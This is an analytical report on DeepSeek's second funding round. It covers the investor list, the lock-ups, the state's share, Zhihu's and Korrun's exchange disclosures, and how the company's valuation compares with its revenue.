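Most of the first round's investors had agreed not to sell for five years. Nobody has reported that the second round's investors signed the same clause, and the registry does not record lock-ups. 郑's article in November confirmed the separation of money and votes but did not mention a lock-up. The most direct evidence still comes from the participant who told 邹 in August, well before the investors signed, that the lock-up might fall to three years.

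A three-year lock-up would add little to the legal minimum if DeepSeek goes public as planned. 虎嗅 explains that, under the securities regulator's rules, anyone who becomes a shareholder in the 12 months before a company applies for a listing must hold the shares for 36 months. If DeepSeek applies at the end of 2026, the rule would let the second round's investors sell in 2029 at the earliest. A five-year lock-up would delay sales until 2031, when the first round's lock-up ends.

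The first round's shares are also recent enough to fall under the 36-month rule, so the rule would probably apply to the National AI Industry Investment Fund too, even though the fund's contract with DeepSeek exempts it from the lock-up.

The end of a lock-up would not by itself let Chengyan's investors sell DeepSeek shares. The partnership owns the shares, so Hangzhou Chengce would decide whether to sell them unless the partnership agreement provides otherwise.

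## Who the 31 investors are

The partners in Hangzhou Chengyan include internet companies, telecoms carriers, insurers and venture capital firms. The percentages below come from the registry entries that 智东西 published. The sums assume every partner paid the same price as Tencent.

| Trade | Investor | Share of Hangzhou Chengyan (%) | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Tencent | 9.5653 | 10.0 |
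| | Meituan | 2.8696 | 3.0 |
| | NetEase | 2.3913 | 2.5 |
| | Ctrip | 1.4348 | 1.5 |
| | Xiaohongshu | 0.9565 | 1.0 |
| Batteries | CATL (three funds) | 9.5653 | 10.0 |
| Telecoms | China Mobile | 7.6522 | 8.0 |
| | China Telecom | 2.8696 | 3.0 |
| Chips | Shixi Capital fund | about 3.35 | 3.5 |
| | SMIC Juyuan fund | 1.5974 | 1.7 |
| | GigaDevice | 1.4348 | 1.5 |
| Electronics, appliances and cars | vivo | 2.8696 | 3.0 |
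| | Midea | 2.8696 | 3.0 |
| | Luxshare | 2.7739 | 2.9 |
| | Geely | 0.9565 | 1.0 |
| Securities and insurance | CITIC Securities | 7.6522 | 8.0 |
| | China Life (linked fund) | 4.7826 | 5.0 |
| | CICC and Hegang fund | 1.4348 | 1.5 |
| | CICC Pucheng | 0.4783 | 0.5 |
| Investment firms | Monolith fund | 7.1740 | 7.5 |
| | Boyu Capital | 3.3479 | 3.5 |
| | CPE Yuanfeng | 3.3479 | 3.5 |
| | Loyal Valley Capital | 3.3479 | 3.5 |
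| | Shixiang | 3.3479 | 3.5 |
| | IDG Capital | 3.3236 | 3.5 |
| | Gaorong Capital | 2.8696 | 3.0 |
| | Legend Capital | 2.8696 | 3.0 |
| | Hengdian Capital | 1.4348 | 1.5 |
| | Hongzhuo Capital | 1.4348 | 1.5 |

CATL invested through three funds, which put in about 5.14, 4.64 and 0.21 billion yuan. Counting them as one investor reduces the 31 partners to 29 investors, or 28 if the two vehicles of the investment bank CICC also count as one. Either count is consistent with The Information's "nearly 30". 东方财富网 reports that CATL's 10 billion yuan includes money from its chairman, Zeng Yuqun, but the published entries do not show how much. 杨 gives the Shixi fund's share only as "over 3.3%". Subtracting the other partners' shares from 100% leaves about 3.35%.

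These are stakes in Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. Tencent's 9.5653 percent therefore gives it an indirect stake of 1.65 percent in DeepSeek. Including the shares from the first round, at the price Baptista calculated, Tencent would own about 4 percent of DeepSeek and CATL about 2.8 percent.

In August, 邹 reported that Liang preferred industrial investors more strongly than he had in the first round. The list of investors only partly supports this. The number of industrial companies that invested through their own vehicles rose from four to thirteen, but these thirteen and the two chip funds supplied 53 percent of Chengyan's money. In the first round, Tencent, CATL, JD.com and NetEase had supplied about two thirds of the outside money. The second round doubled in size after August, which probably left more room for financial investors.

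### How CXMT and SMIC came in

The Information named the large chip makers ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and SMIC among the investors but did not say how much they invested, 智东西 reported. CXMT is China's leading maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers and servers. SMIC is a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. Neither is a partner in Hangzhou Chengyan.

The investors include a fund linked to SMIC Juyuan, an investment firm that SMIC backs, according to 投中网's *朱一明做VC，给DeepSeek准备了50亿* (2026), so SMIC's route into the round is fairly clear. The fund put in about 1.7 billion yuan, though some of that may be other investors' money.

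CXMT's route is harder to trace but probably runs through its chairman, Zhu Yiming, who also founded and controls GigaDevice, a memory chip designer with no factories of its own. GigaDevice set up the investment firm Shixi Capital together with Shixi's managers. In August, Zou's sources expected Shixi to invest about 5 billion yuan, including 1.5 billion for GigaDevice, and two investors close to Shixi said Zhu was directing the whole investment.

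The registry closely matches this plan. GigaDevice invested 1.5 billion yuan under its own name, and a fund called Hangzhou Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1 invested about 3.5 billion, which adds up to the expected 5 billion. The Information's listing of "CXMT and its chairman" most likely refers to at least part of the Shixi fund's money.

The Information also attributed about 42 percent of the money from both rounds to technology companies, which supports this reading. Without GigaDevice and Shixi, the known payments by Tencent, CATL and the other companies outside finance and telecoms make up about 38 percent, and adding Zhu's 5 billion yuan raises that to about 41 percent. The Information therefore probably counted the Shixi fund as a company's money, although the first round's smaller investors could also explain part of the difference.

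It is still uncertain whether CXMT itself paid, because the published registry reports do not name the Shixi fund's limited partners. 姚 (2026), in *存储巨头长鑫科技出手做LP，半导体产业资本加速布局*, showed that CXMT often invests as a limited partner in other firms' funds. In one fund set up shortly before that article, a CXMT subsidiary supplied 1.173 billion of the 3.91 billion yuan. But 何 (2026), in *朱一明，投了梁文锋*, describes Shixi as GigaDevice's investment channel and says CXMT has a separate one, Qihang. Zhu could also have used personal money. He owned 51 percent of an earlier partnership, originally named after Shixi and CXMT, that was an important early investor in CXMT.

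### What the suppliers could gain

DeepSeek could be a large customer for a memory maker. A server running a large model must keep the model's parameters and the working data of many conversations in memory, so demand for DRAM grows with the use of AI. In return, 投中网 argues, Zhu's companies could offer DeepSeek a secure domestic supply and memory suited to its needs. That would be valuable while memory is scarce worldwide and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips.

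何 compares the investment to an insurance policy on the next ten years of demand for CXMT's and GigaDevice's products. The comparison is misleading because insurance pays out when business is bad. If demand for AI collapsed, memory sales would fall and DeepSeek's shares would probably lose value at the same time.

GigaDevice's investment in DeepSeek makes more sense as a way to win a customer, or to invest the profits of an unusually good year, than as protection against the next slump. The company does have reason to fear a slump, since its net profit fell by more than 90 percent in 2023, to 160 million yuan, before reaching 11.07 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But the investment was equal to about 8 percent of the 18.86 billion yuan in cash it held at the end of September.

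Zheng (2026) reported in *Nearly 200 Funds Owned by DeepSeek’s Founder Sign Up* that 194 of Liang's hedge funds had also subscribed to CXMT's IPO in July. They received shares worth about 175 million yuan, and their paper profit on the first day was more than 820 million yuan, according to 邹.

This is weak evidence of a close tie between the two companies. The IPO was expected to raise 57.9 billion yuan, and 10,907 investment accounts made valid bids, according to 金融界's *梁文锋，打新长鑫* (2026). Liang's funds bought about 0.3 percent of the offering, and a quantitative fund may subscribe to a popular IPO just to make money. DeepSeek's own purchase in August of 141 million yuan of shares in the robot maker Unitree is better evidence of an industrial strategy. DeepSeek bought the shares in a placement alongside companies with strategic or long-term ties to Unitree, and it agreed to hold them for 36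 months.

Some of DeepSeek's other investors would also benefit if it bought CXMT's memory. 金融界 reported that Tencent and Legend Capital were CXMT shareholders before its IPO, and 证券时报's *大厂布局长鑫科技* also names Midea. These investors therefore have another reason to bring the two companies together, but the overlap could simply reflect how few Chinese investors can afford stakes this large.

SMIC could gain orders if DeepSeek switches to Chinese AI chips, including any it designs itself. Luxshare, best known for assembling Apple products, also makes cables and connectors for data centres, so it could supply DeepSeek's planned sites.

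China Mobile and China Telecom run data centres and cloud services as well as phone networks. They could rent computing power to DeepSeek and sell its models to their existing business cloud customers. They would collect rent even if DeepSeek made no profit, but their income from reselling would depend on demand for the models. China Mobile invested 8 billion yuan, half a billion more than Meituan, vivo and GigaDevice combined, so it may expect more than a financial return.

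CATL's industrial motive is the least obvious. Besides car batteries, it sells large battery systems, which data centres can use for backup power and a steady electricity supply. But 10 billion yuan is a lot to spend on winning one battery customer. CATL doubled its investment from the first round despite the higher price, which suggests that it also expects DeepSeek's value to rise.

All these supply links are conjecture. Liu notes that chip investors have close ties to the supply chain for computing power and that carriers connect cloud services with business customers, but she reports no contracts between DeepSeek and these investors.

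### Companies that could use the models

In the clearest report of planned cooperation, a person familiar with the deal told 杨 that some of the internet platforms in the round would later do business with DeepSeek. The article does not name the platforms or the projects. The platforms could include Tencent, Meituan, NetEase, Ctrip and Xiaohongshu.

Several of the investors could use language models in their own products. Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat, where an AI agent could handle payments and bookings. Meituan delivers meals and Ctrip sells travel, so both could let an agent place orders for customers. Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, has many posts about products and places, which a model could search and summarise. NetEase could use models for characters in its games.

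The manufacturers could build DeepSeek's models into their devices. Vivo makes phones, Midea makes household appliances and Geely makes cars, all of which increasingly come with voice assistants. 刘 points out that phone and appliance makers control the devices through which people would reach a model. DeepSeek has no hardware of its own, so being built into these devices could bring it many new users.

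But none of these companies needs to own DeepSeek shares to use its models. Anyone can download R1, and Tencent added it to its Yuanbao chatbot in February 2025, more than a year before becoming a shareholder. Tencent also develops its own Hunyuan models. An investment might bring early access, technical help or priority when computing power is short, but no report says DeepSeek promised any of these.

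A small stake also gives a customer little protection against higher prices. In August, DeepSeek raised V4-Flash's peak-hour prices by 200 to 400 percent, according to 邹. Meituan's 3 billion yuan bought a look-through stake of about 0.5 percent. If DeepSeek charged Meituan an extra 100 yuan and kept it all as profit, Meituan's share of that profit would be about half a yuan.

Most industrial investors nonetheless saw possible cooperation on technology and business as the main attraction, according to 杨. Many contributors also wanted to support Chinese AI models, while financial investors focused on the valuation and their expected return. CITIC Securities has a different interest, because it is reportedly preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing and would earn fees from it.

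### The state's share

According to The Information, state investors supplied about 27 percent of the second round, up from 2 percent of the first. Readers can check the 27 percent figure against the partner list, but the result depends on what counts as a state investor.

The table starts with the investors whose state ownership is clearest and adds the others step by step. It includes about 1 billion yuan from the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which invested outside Hangzhou Chengyan. Percentages are of the full 105.5 billion yuan.

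| Investors counted as state | Billion yuan | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the National AI Industry Investment Fund | 17.0 | 16% |
| Adding CICC's two vehicles | 19.0 | 18% |
| Adding CITIC Securities | 27.0 | 26% |
| Adding the SMIC Juyuan fund | 28.7 | 27% |
| Adding CPE Yuanfeng | 32.2 | 30% |

The Information's figure fits the fourth row. 智东西's summary of the report describes SMIC as state-owned and lists China Mobile, China Telecom, CICC, CITIC Securities and China Life as state investors. According to the summary, these institutions each put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan. The lower end matches CICC's two vehicles combined, and the upper end matches China Mobile and CITIC Securities.

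The total for both rounds, of which The Information put the state's share at about 19 percent, gives the same answer. Adding the first round's 1 billion yuan of state money to the fourth row gives 29.7 billion yuan out of 156.5 billion, or 19 percent. Without the SMIC fund, the share would round to 18 percent.

The state's share depends most on whether CITIC Securities is counted. Leaving out the company's 8 billion yuan would cut the share from 27 to about 20 percent. Its largest shareholder is the state-owned group CITIC, which owns well under half of it. Including the company is reasonable because the Chinese state can influence a business without owning most of its shares, but a reader who takes "state investors" to mean majority-owned companies would overestimate their share.

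Counting CPE Yuanfeng as a state investor could raise the state share, because the firm grew out of CITIC's private equity business. Other state money is harder to count because it enters through private funds. For example, the Monolith fund's backers include the mining company Zijin, whose largest shareholder is a local government company. The funds counted as state investors may also contain some private money.

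The state supplied 2 percent of the first round's total, which included Liang's own money, and about 3 percent of the outside money. The rise to 27 percent is large by either measure.

The state got a much smaller share of DeepSeek itself. At the second round's price, 28.7 billion yuan buys about 4.7 percent of the company, nearly all of it without votes. The paragraph requested from one state fund's manager suggests that state investors also competed for places like everyone else. Government encouragement is still possible, but this does not look like a state purchase imposed on Liang.

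### How DeepSeek chose its investors

Most of the first round's backers used their priority to invest again. Tencent, CATL, NetEase, Monolith, IDG, Loyal Valley and Shixiang did so through Hangzhou Chengyan. Together with the National AI Industry Investment Fund, they supplied about 41 billion yuan, or 39 percent of the round.

These earlier backers bought far more than they needed to avoid dilution. The round increased registered capital by 21.1 percent at a price 42 percent higher than in the first round, so an investor could keep its percentage by adding about 0.3 yuan for every yuan it had paid in the first round. NetEase and Monolith each needed about 0.9 billion yuan, but NetEase invested 2.5 billion and Monolith 7.5 billion. Their priority therefore let earlier backers enlarge their stakes while others were still waiting for a place.

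Newcomers had to pass a review, and so did the people and companies behind the funds. Several fund managers wanted money from one would-be limited partner. DeepSeek rejected that investor after receiving its name, a person familiar with the matter told 杨. Some industrial companies that got access had to invest through funds run by investment firms instead of joining Hangzhou Chengyan themselves.

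It is unclear how DeepSeek decided who could join directly. In September, 投中网 wrote that Liang had set a minimum of 5 billion yuan for direct investment, but the final list shows that Xiaohongshu and Geely became partners with 1 billion each. Only Tencent, CATL, China Mobile, CITIC Securities, Monolith and the fund linked to China Life reached 5 billion. DeepSeek may have dropped the minimum when it enlarged the round, or 投中网's report may have been wrong.

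An industrial company may find it easier to accept the scant information and fixed terms, because it can learn about DeepSeek by working with it and benefit from that work even if the shares do badly. A financial fund can profit only from the shares. Many funds still joined, which is a sign of strong demand but little evidence of whether the price was right.

### Who stayed out

Some potential investors turned down the deal. One was the state investor whose rules did not allow the partnership structure. Others estimated their return after taxes and other costs and decided to wait, 杨 reported. These costs matter more at the second round's higher price.

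JD.com is the only large outside investor from the first round missing from the new list. It invested 3 billion yuan in that round for about 0.85 percent of DeepSeek. If it invested nothing more, the new shares reduced its stake to about 0.71 percent. No reason for its absence has emerged, and it may have invested through someone else's fund.

An investment platform owned by the city of Hefei, where CXMT is based, is missing too. 邹 had listed it among the parties in talks in August, alongside Shixi, SMIC Juyuan, Boyu and CPE Yuanfeng, all of which appear in the registry. The talks may have failed, or the city may have invested through one of the funds. Alibaba, which had discussed investing in the first round, is not on the list either, and there is no report that it sought a place in the second. It develops the competing Qwen models, which would give both companies a reason to avoid a deal.

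## What listed companies disclosed to stock exchanges

Some of the companies behind DeepSeek's funding are publicly listed and had to disclose it to their shareholders. Their filings contain amounts and percentages that DeepSeek never published. The question-and-answer site Zhihu disclosed that it put 1.5 billion yuan into the Monolith fund. The luggage maker Anhui Korrun's filing on its much smaller investment in the first round revealed DeepSeek's valuation.

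### When a company has to disclose an investment

In Hong Kong, whether a listed company must disclose a deal depends mainly on the deal's size relative to the company's assets, profits, revenue and market value. If any of these ratios reaches 5 percent, the company must publish an announcement. An acquisition that reaches 25 percent is a "major transaction", and the company must also send its shareholders a detailed circular and win their approval. Separately, listed companies must promptly disclose inside information likely to move their share price.

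The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges usually require a company to disclose a deal when it reaches 10 percent of measures such as the company's total or net assets. The thresholds are much lower for deals with related parties, such as a business that a director controls. Shenzhen also requires companies to disclose investments of any size made alongside a professional fund manager. A company whose shares have traded unusually for several days must publish a notice about possible reasons.

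As a result, smaller companies had to disclose more about DeepSeek than larger ones. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan and China Mobile 8 billion, but both companies are so big that these sums fall far below the disclosure thresholds. Korrun, a much smaller company, had to report an investment of 40 million yuan.

A filing is better evidence than a press report because a company can be punished for a false filing, while an unnamed source who exaggerates to a reporter risks much less. In Hong Kong, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly publish false information that is likely to affect a share price. On the mainland, the regulator can fine a company up to 10 million yuan for a false filing, and shareholders can sue for their losses. Zhihu also trades in New York and files its announcements with the American regulator.

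A listed company vouches only for its own statements, and it can word them to reveal little. Korrun knew what it had paid and what share it had received, but it did not have to explain how DeepSeek had set the price.

### Korrun's 40 million yuan

On 16 July 2026, Korrun published a progress notice on a related-party investment. *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* and related coverage in 证券时报 give the details. A Korrun subsidiary had put 40 million yuan into Tianjin Lisi Xingling, the fund Monolith used for the first round. By 15 July, the fund had put all of its 2.9 billion yuan into Hangzhou Chengli, the first round's limited partnership. This gave the fund an indirect stake of 0.8265 percent in DeepSeek and Korrun a look-through stake of 0.0114 percent.

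Dividing the 2.9 billion yuan payment by the 0.8265 percent stake it bought gives a post-money valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, the figure Baptista also reached. Korrun's numbers are consistent with that valuation but less precise, because a stake rounded to 0.0114 percent fits any valuation between about 349 and 352 billion yuan.

The company registry supports this result. At this price, the 15 million yuan of registered capital that DeepSeek had before the outside investors joined was worth almost exactly 320 billion yuan. Negotiators tend to agree on round numbers, so 320 billion yuan was probably the valuation in the contracts.

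Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) called the filing "a rare glimpse into the company's finances". It also corrected press reports that Monolith had invested 3 billion yuan in the first round.

The supplement maker By-Health invested through the same fund and disclosed its stake on the same day, but its filing is a less useful guide to the valuation than Korrun's because it gives the stake only as 0.04 percent. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.035 to 0.045 percent, and the same payment would imply a valuation more than a quarter higher at 0.035 percent than at 0.045 percent. This is probably why Securities Times (证券时报), which used both companies' filings, estimated the valuation at 320 to 350 billion yuan.

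Lisi Xingling's partner list also shows some state money that the press had missed. A fund linked to the Zhejiang provincial government held 6.8966 percent of the 2.9 billion yuan (200 million), a Beijing state fund 5.5172 percent (160 million) and a fund set up by the state-owned Shanghai United Media Group 4.1379 percent (120 million). The Information had put state money at about 2 percent of the first round, which matches the National AI Industry Investment Fund's 1 billion yuan alone. Adding these 480 million yuan raises the share to about 3 percent.

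That day a third company, the medical device maker Andon Health, disclosed an indirect investment of 750 million yuan, in a notice about unusual trading in its shares. If all of this money reached DeepSeek at the first round's price, it bought a stake of about 0.21 percent, nearly 19 times Korrun's.

证券时报 counted more than 20 other mainland-listed companies with indirect stakes. They included CATL, the liquor maker Yanghe and several of China's largest banks, which had invested in a national environmental fund that had a stake. Some of these connections are too remote to give the listed company meaningful exposure to DeepSeek, even if it appears in a list of DeepSeek stocks. One example is a bank that owns part of a fund that owns part of another fund.

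### Zhihu's plan for a fund with no named targets

Zhihu first announced its plan on 6 September 2026, two days after a wholly owned subsidiary agreed to put 1.5 billion yuan into the Monolith fund as a limited partner. The notice, summarised in 金融界's *知乎-W(02390.HK)附属拟出资15亿元认购AI领域基金权益* (2026), did not mention DeepSeek. It described the fund, set up in May, as a blind pool, in which investors commit money before the manager has chosen what to buy. Zhihu would have no part in the manager's investment decisions.

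The notice listed foundation models, AI infrastructure, robotics and AI applications as the fund's main fields. According to China Money Network's *Zhihu Inc. Enters AI Investment Fund, Eyes Emerging Technologies in China* (2026), the fund would focus on early- to mid-stage companies in mainland China, and the deal was a major transaction that needed shareholders' approval.

Zhihu's directors said they were investing mainly because a professional manager could find and assess AI companies better than Zhihu could, and because knowledge of those companies might help Zhihu's own AI products, such as its search tool and the expert data it sells to model developers. But they acknowledged that any cooperation would depend on what the fund bought and that Zhihu would have to assess each opportunity separately, according to 金融界's *知乎-W(02390)拟出资15亿元认购基金有限合伙权益* (2026). They also said the investment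 did not change Zhihu's main business.

凤凰网科技 reported that Zhihu sent its shareholders the circular on 24 September and published another notice about the investment on 21 October. Hong Kong companies normally have to give at least 14 days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, so the vote almost certainly took place in October or later. Shareholders must have approved the plan, because the agreement depended on their consent and the registry later listed Zhihu's subsidiary as a partner in the fund. Perfect World announced on 22 October that the fund had finished raising money.

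Zhihu confirmed the connection to DeepSeek in a voluntary announcement on the evening of 23 November. It said that the fund had obtained a low single-digit percentage of DeepSeek through an investment vehicle and that Zhihu's share of the fund was below 30 percent, according to 金融界's *知乎-W(02390.HK)通过基金间接投资DeepSeek* (2026). The connection could already be inferred a few days earlier, when the registry listed the Monolith fund among Hangzhou Chengyan's partners.

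TechNode's *Zhihu discloses indirect investment in DeepSeek through fund* (2026) reported that Zhihu gave neither the amount it had invested nor its own effective stake. The November announcement omitted both, but the September notice had already given the amount.

### Did Zhihu know it was buying DeepSeek?

The fund is very different from the one the September notice described. Its only investment is Hangzhou Chengyan, according to 中金在线's *账上资金42亿，知乎斥15亿间接投资DeepSeek* (2026). At the price calculated from the registry, the fund paid about 7.5 billion yuan for its share. It had raised 7.52 billion, so roughly 20 million is left, which might cover its costs but not another sizable investment. DeepSeek, with a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, is also an unusual choice for a fund meant for early- to mid-stage companies.

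Zhihu probably expected at least some of its money to go to DeepSeek. Bloomberg had reported in early August that Monolith was in talks to join the round. On 31 August, when DeepSeek and its investors were close to a deal, Zhihu set up the subsidiary that made the investment. Zhihu signed the agreement four days later. DeepSeek also checked the people and companies behind the funds that took part, so someone had to give it Zhihu's name.

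A shareholder who relied on the September notice would have expected a specialist to spread the risk across a portfolio of AI companies, but Zhihu's 1.5 billion yuan depends almost entirely on one company. That does not make the notice false. The round had not closed, the manager may have had no binding agreement, and Zhihu may have promised to keep the talks confidential.

### How much of DeepSeek Zhihu owns

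The "low single-digit" stake in Zhihu's announcement belongs to the fund. Zhihu's part is much smaller, as multiplying the shares along the chain shows.

| Owner | Share of the next entity | Look-through stake in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 17.265% of DeepSeek | 17.265% |
| Monolith fund | 7.174% of Hangzhou Chengyan | 1.24% |
| Zhihu | 19.95% of the Monolith fund | 0.25% |

Zhihu's 19.95 percent comes from registry data cited by 中金在线 and equals 1.5 billion yuan divided by 7.52 billion. At a post-money valuation of 605.5 billion yuan, 0.25 percent of DeepSeek is worth about 1.5 billion, so Zhihu paid the same price as the other investors. This comparison excludes the fees and profit share that a fund manager normally takes, which will reduce what Zhihu gets back.

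Some headlines left it unclear whose stake this was. 凤凰网科技, for example, reported in its headline that Zhihu had invested through a fund and that the holding was "low single-digit", but explained only in the article that the fund held the shares. The stake can't be Zhihu's own, because even 1 percent of DeepSeek would have cost about 6 billion yuan, far more than all of Zhihu's cash.

Zhihu has no influence over DeepSeek either, since the fund, like Hangzhou Chengyan's other investors, has no vote.

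### The fund's other listed backers

The Monolith fund's listed backers also include Zijin Mining, Litong Electronics, Perfect World, the video site Bilibili, the bubble tea chain Mixue and the chip designer MetaX. Zhihu is the largest limited partner, so none of these companies can have put in more than 1.5 billion yuan or hold more than 0.25 percent of DeepSeek through the fund. All the other partners together supplied about 6.02 billion yuan. Every 100 million yuan in the fund corresponds to about 0.016 percent of DeepSeek.

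How much these companies had to disclose depends on their size as well as the amount they invested. Even the largest possible investment would matter little to Zijin's shareholders because the company's yearly revenue exceeds 300 billion yuan, but the same sum could be one of the biggest investments a smaller company ever made.

GigaDevice invested the same amount as Zhihu, but directly in Hangzhou Chengyan, without a fund manager. Both companies have a look-through stake of about 0.25 percent. The investment was a much smaller risk for GigaDevice because it used a far smaller share of its cash.

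### How Zhihu's shares reacted

New York traders reacted first to Zhihu's announcement because their market opened that evening, Chinese time. Zhihu's American shares closed up about 16 percent at $2.35, and its Hong Kong shares had risen 10 percent by late the next morning, 金融界 reported. That afternoon the Hong Kong shares were up more than 12 percent at HK$6.11, according to 格隆汇's *港股异动丨知乎大涨超12%，间接持股DeepSeek，AI资产价值迎重新定价* (2026).

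The jump recovered only roughly a fifth of an earlier fall. Zhihu bought back American shares at $3.64 each on 30 September, according to its filing of 2 October, and they closed at about $2.03 on the last trading day before the announcement. Shareholders had known about the planned fund since early September, but that does not show that the plan caused the fall.

Percentages in the buyback filing imply that Zhihu has about 260 million ordinary shares, with three ordinary shares to one American share. At the September price, the company was worth about 2.1 billion yuan. Its investment in the fund equalled about 70 percent of that, which is why the deal counted as a major transaction. After the jump in November, Zhihu was worth about 1.4 billion yuan, less than it had agreed to put into the fund.

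The 16 percent rise added roughly 185 million yuan to Zhihu's market value. In theory, buying shares at a fair price should add nothing to the buyer's value, because the buyer gives up an equal amount of cash. Investors may have thought DeepSeek was worth more than Zhihu had paid, perhaps because few of them had any other way to buy into it before an IPO. Or they may have been relieved to learn where the money had gone, after two months in which the fund could have bought almost anything. The share price alone does not show which explanation is right.

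The 16 percent rise in Zhihu's shares suggests that the unclear headlines misled few traders. Anyone who believed that Zhihu had obtained even 1 percent of DeepSeek for 1.5 billion yuan would have expected an immediate profit of about 4.5 billion yuan, several times Zhihu's market value. If many traders had believed this, the shares would have risen far more.

### The chief executive's defence

Zhihu published its third-quarter results on 24 November, and the investment was one of the main subjects of its investor call that evening. Zhou Yuan, Zhihu's founder and chief executive, called it a long-term strategic decision made after thorough research, 中金在线 reported. Zhou said Zhihu had a clear view of the investment's goals, funding and long-term value. *知乎CEO回应间接投资DeepSeek* (杨, 2026) reports that he also presented it as a way to take part in the wider AI industry and look for long-term cooperation.

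The claim of thorough research is hard to reconcile with the September notice, in which Zhihu said that the fund had no targets yet and that Zhihu would not help choose them. Zhou may have meant research into the fund and its manager, but if the research was into DeepSeek, Zhihu knew more in September than it disclosed in the notice.

Before this, Zhihu's only known direct investment in an AI company was in 2023, when it led an early round of tens of millions of yuan for the model developer ModelBest. The new investment was dozens of times larger.

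Zhou promised that Zhihu would not sacrifice its main business or financial stability for strategic investments. The accounts mostly support this. Zhihu held 4.24 billion yuan in cash, deposits and short-term investments at the end of September, probably before it paid for its share of the fund. That 1.5 billion yuan share was about 35 percent of the total, leaving roughly 2.7 billion, about as much as the company's 2025 revenue. In the third quarter, Zhihu had an adjusted net loss of 30.8 million yuan on revenue of 659 million, a rate of loss it could sustain for many years.

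Even so, Zhihu put about 40 times its 2025 adjusted net profit into the fund. That profit was 37.9 million yuan, its first in five years. Zhihu probably won't be able to sell before 2029, so it can't count on the money if its business gets worse.

A stronger objection is that Zhihu had a better use for the cash. Its market value was about a third of its cash and short-term investments, before subtracting what it owed. Buying back shares at that price would have increased the assets behind each remaining share without a bet on another company's business. Zhou said that Zhihu would continue its buybacks, but they are small. The 2 October filing lists nearly 60 purchases totalling 6.7 million shares, at a cost of about $7 million, or 50 million yuan.

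Zhihu could not easily have spent 1.5 billion yuan that way, because few of its shares trade each day and large purchases would have driven up the price. It could have paid a special dividend instead. The fund is the better choice only if DeepSeek's shares gain enough by the time Zhihu can sell to make up for the fees and the wait.

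## The valuation, DeepSeek's revenue and Liang Wenfeng's fortune

Based on the registry figures, DeepSeek was valued at 605.5 billion yuan, or about $91 billion, after the second round. Valuations reported in dollars range from about $75 billion to more than $90 billion. The lowest is the pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan converted into dollars. The others are post-money valuations and differ mainly because they assume different round sizes.

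### Where $86 billion and $90 billion come from

The $86 billion figure appeared in late November in articles about Liang's wealth. Коммерсантъ's *Состояние основателя DeepSeek выросло до $55 млрд* (2026) credits it to The Straits Times. Faisal's *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Is Now Worth $55 Billion* (2026) attributes the estimate of Liang's wealth to the Bloomberg Billionaires Index. Bloomberg almost certainly produced the $86 billion figure too, since it needed a value for DeepSeek to calculate what Liang's shares were worth.

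According to Faisal, the figure is based on a round of roughly 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion. The new shares make up 17.43 percent of DeepSeek, and $15 billion divided by 17.43 percent is $86 billion. So Bloomberg seems to have combined its own rounded October figure for the money raised with exact percentages from the registry. Using The Information's more precise figure of $15.8 billion gives a valuation of just under $91 billion.

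The $90 billion valuation comes from Crunchbase, a database of private companies. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, cites Crunchbase for a $15.9 billion round in October at that valuation. This is close to the registry result. The usual press figure of 615.5 billion yuan converts to about $92 billion.

Exchange rates explain little of the spread. The yuan gained just over 1 percent against the dollar between July and October, which adds about $1 billion to a valuation of this size.

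Singapore dollars have caused larger misunderstandings. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) gives the first-round valuation in Singapore dollars, equivalent to US$51.8 billion. Коммерсантъ gives the second round as about 100 billion yuan, or $19.37 billion, which is the Singapore-dollar equivalent of US$15 billion.

### Revenue and losses

DeepSeek does not publish accounts. The best figures come from an August report in The Information, which cited two people with knowledge of the company's financial data. They put revenue at about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) for January to July 2026, roughly ten times the total for all of 2025. That implies revenue of only about $7 million in 2025, the year R1 made DeepSeek famous.

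The same article reported a net loss of about 715 million yuan, apparently for the same seven months. If so, DeepSeek spent about 2.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue. At that rate, the second round alone would cover more than 80 years of losses, so DeepSeek must be planning to spend far more than it does now.

In mid-July, The Information reported that DeepSeek's annualised revenue was between $400 million and nearly $500 million. Annualised revenue is revenue from a short period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. At $500 million a year, DeepSeek would earn about $42 million a month, which seems hard to reconcile with $70.7 million over seven months.

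Both figures can be right because sales grew so fast. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue rose from $12 million at the end of 2025 ($1 million a month) to $450 million in July ($37.5 million a month). If DeepSeek took in $37.5 million in July, it took in about $33 million from January to June.

Most of the growth must have come late. If revenue had grown by the same percentage every month from December to July, it would have totaled about $90 million over the seven months, well above the reported total. The preview of V4 at the end of April may have sped up sales.

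The Information's annualised figure probably describes only the first days of July. Even at the low end of its range, a month's revenue would be $33 million. If DeepSeek had earned that much in both June and July, only $4 million would be left for January to May, less than it was earning per month in December. The figure may also have included advance payments. Developers pay into a balance and draw it down as their software calls DeepSeek's models through its API. A company normally books such money as revenue only when the customer uses it.

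Sacra's estimate is the only one for the months after July. It puts annualised revenue at $500 million in August and $1 billion in September. Part of that doubling came from higher prices, which Sacra says DeepSeek raised by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5 in late summer while demand held. But revenue would have more than doubled if the increase had applied to every sale and customers had kept buying as much, so either it covered only some sales or customers cut back.

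### How the price compares with revenue

The ratio of valuation to revenue depends heavily on the revenue figure used. The table shows the post-money valuation of $91 billion divided by four different revenue figures.

| Revenue measure | Revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $7 million | 13,000 |
| January to July 2026, scaled to a year | $121 million | 750 |
| Annualised, July (top of the range) | $500 million | 180 |
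| Annualised, September | $1 billion | 91 |

The September figure is the fairest for a round that closed in October, because revenue from the start of the year is a poor measure of a company growing this fast. It is also the least certain, since it rests on one outside estimate.

About a quarter of the valuation is money DeepSeek raised in its two rounds. Subtracting all of it leaves about $67 billion for the business itself, or 67 times September's annualised revenue.

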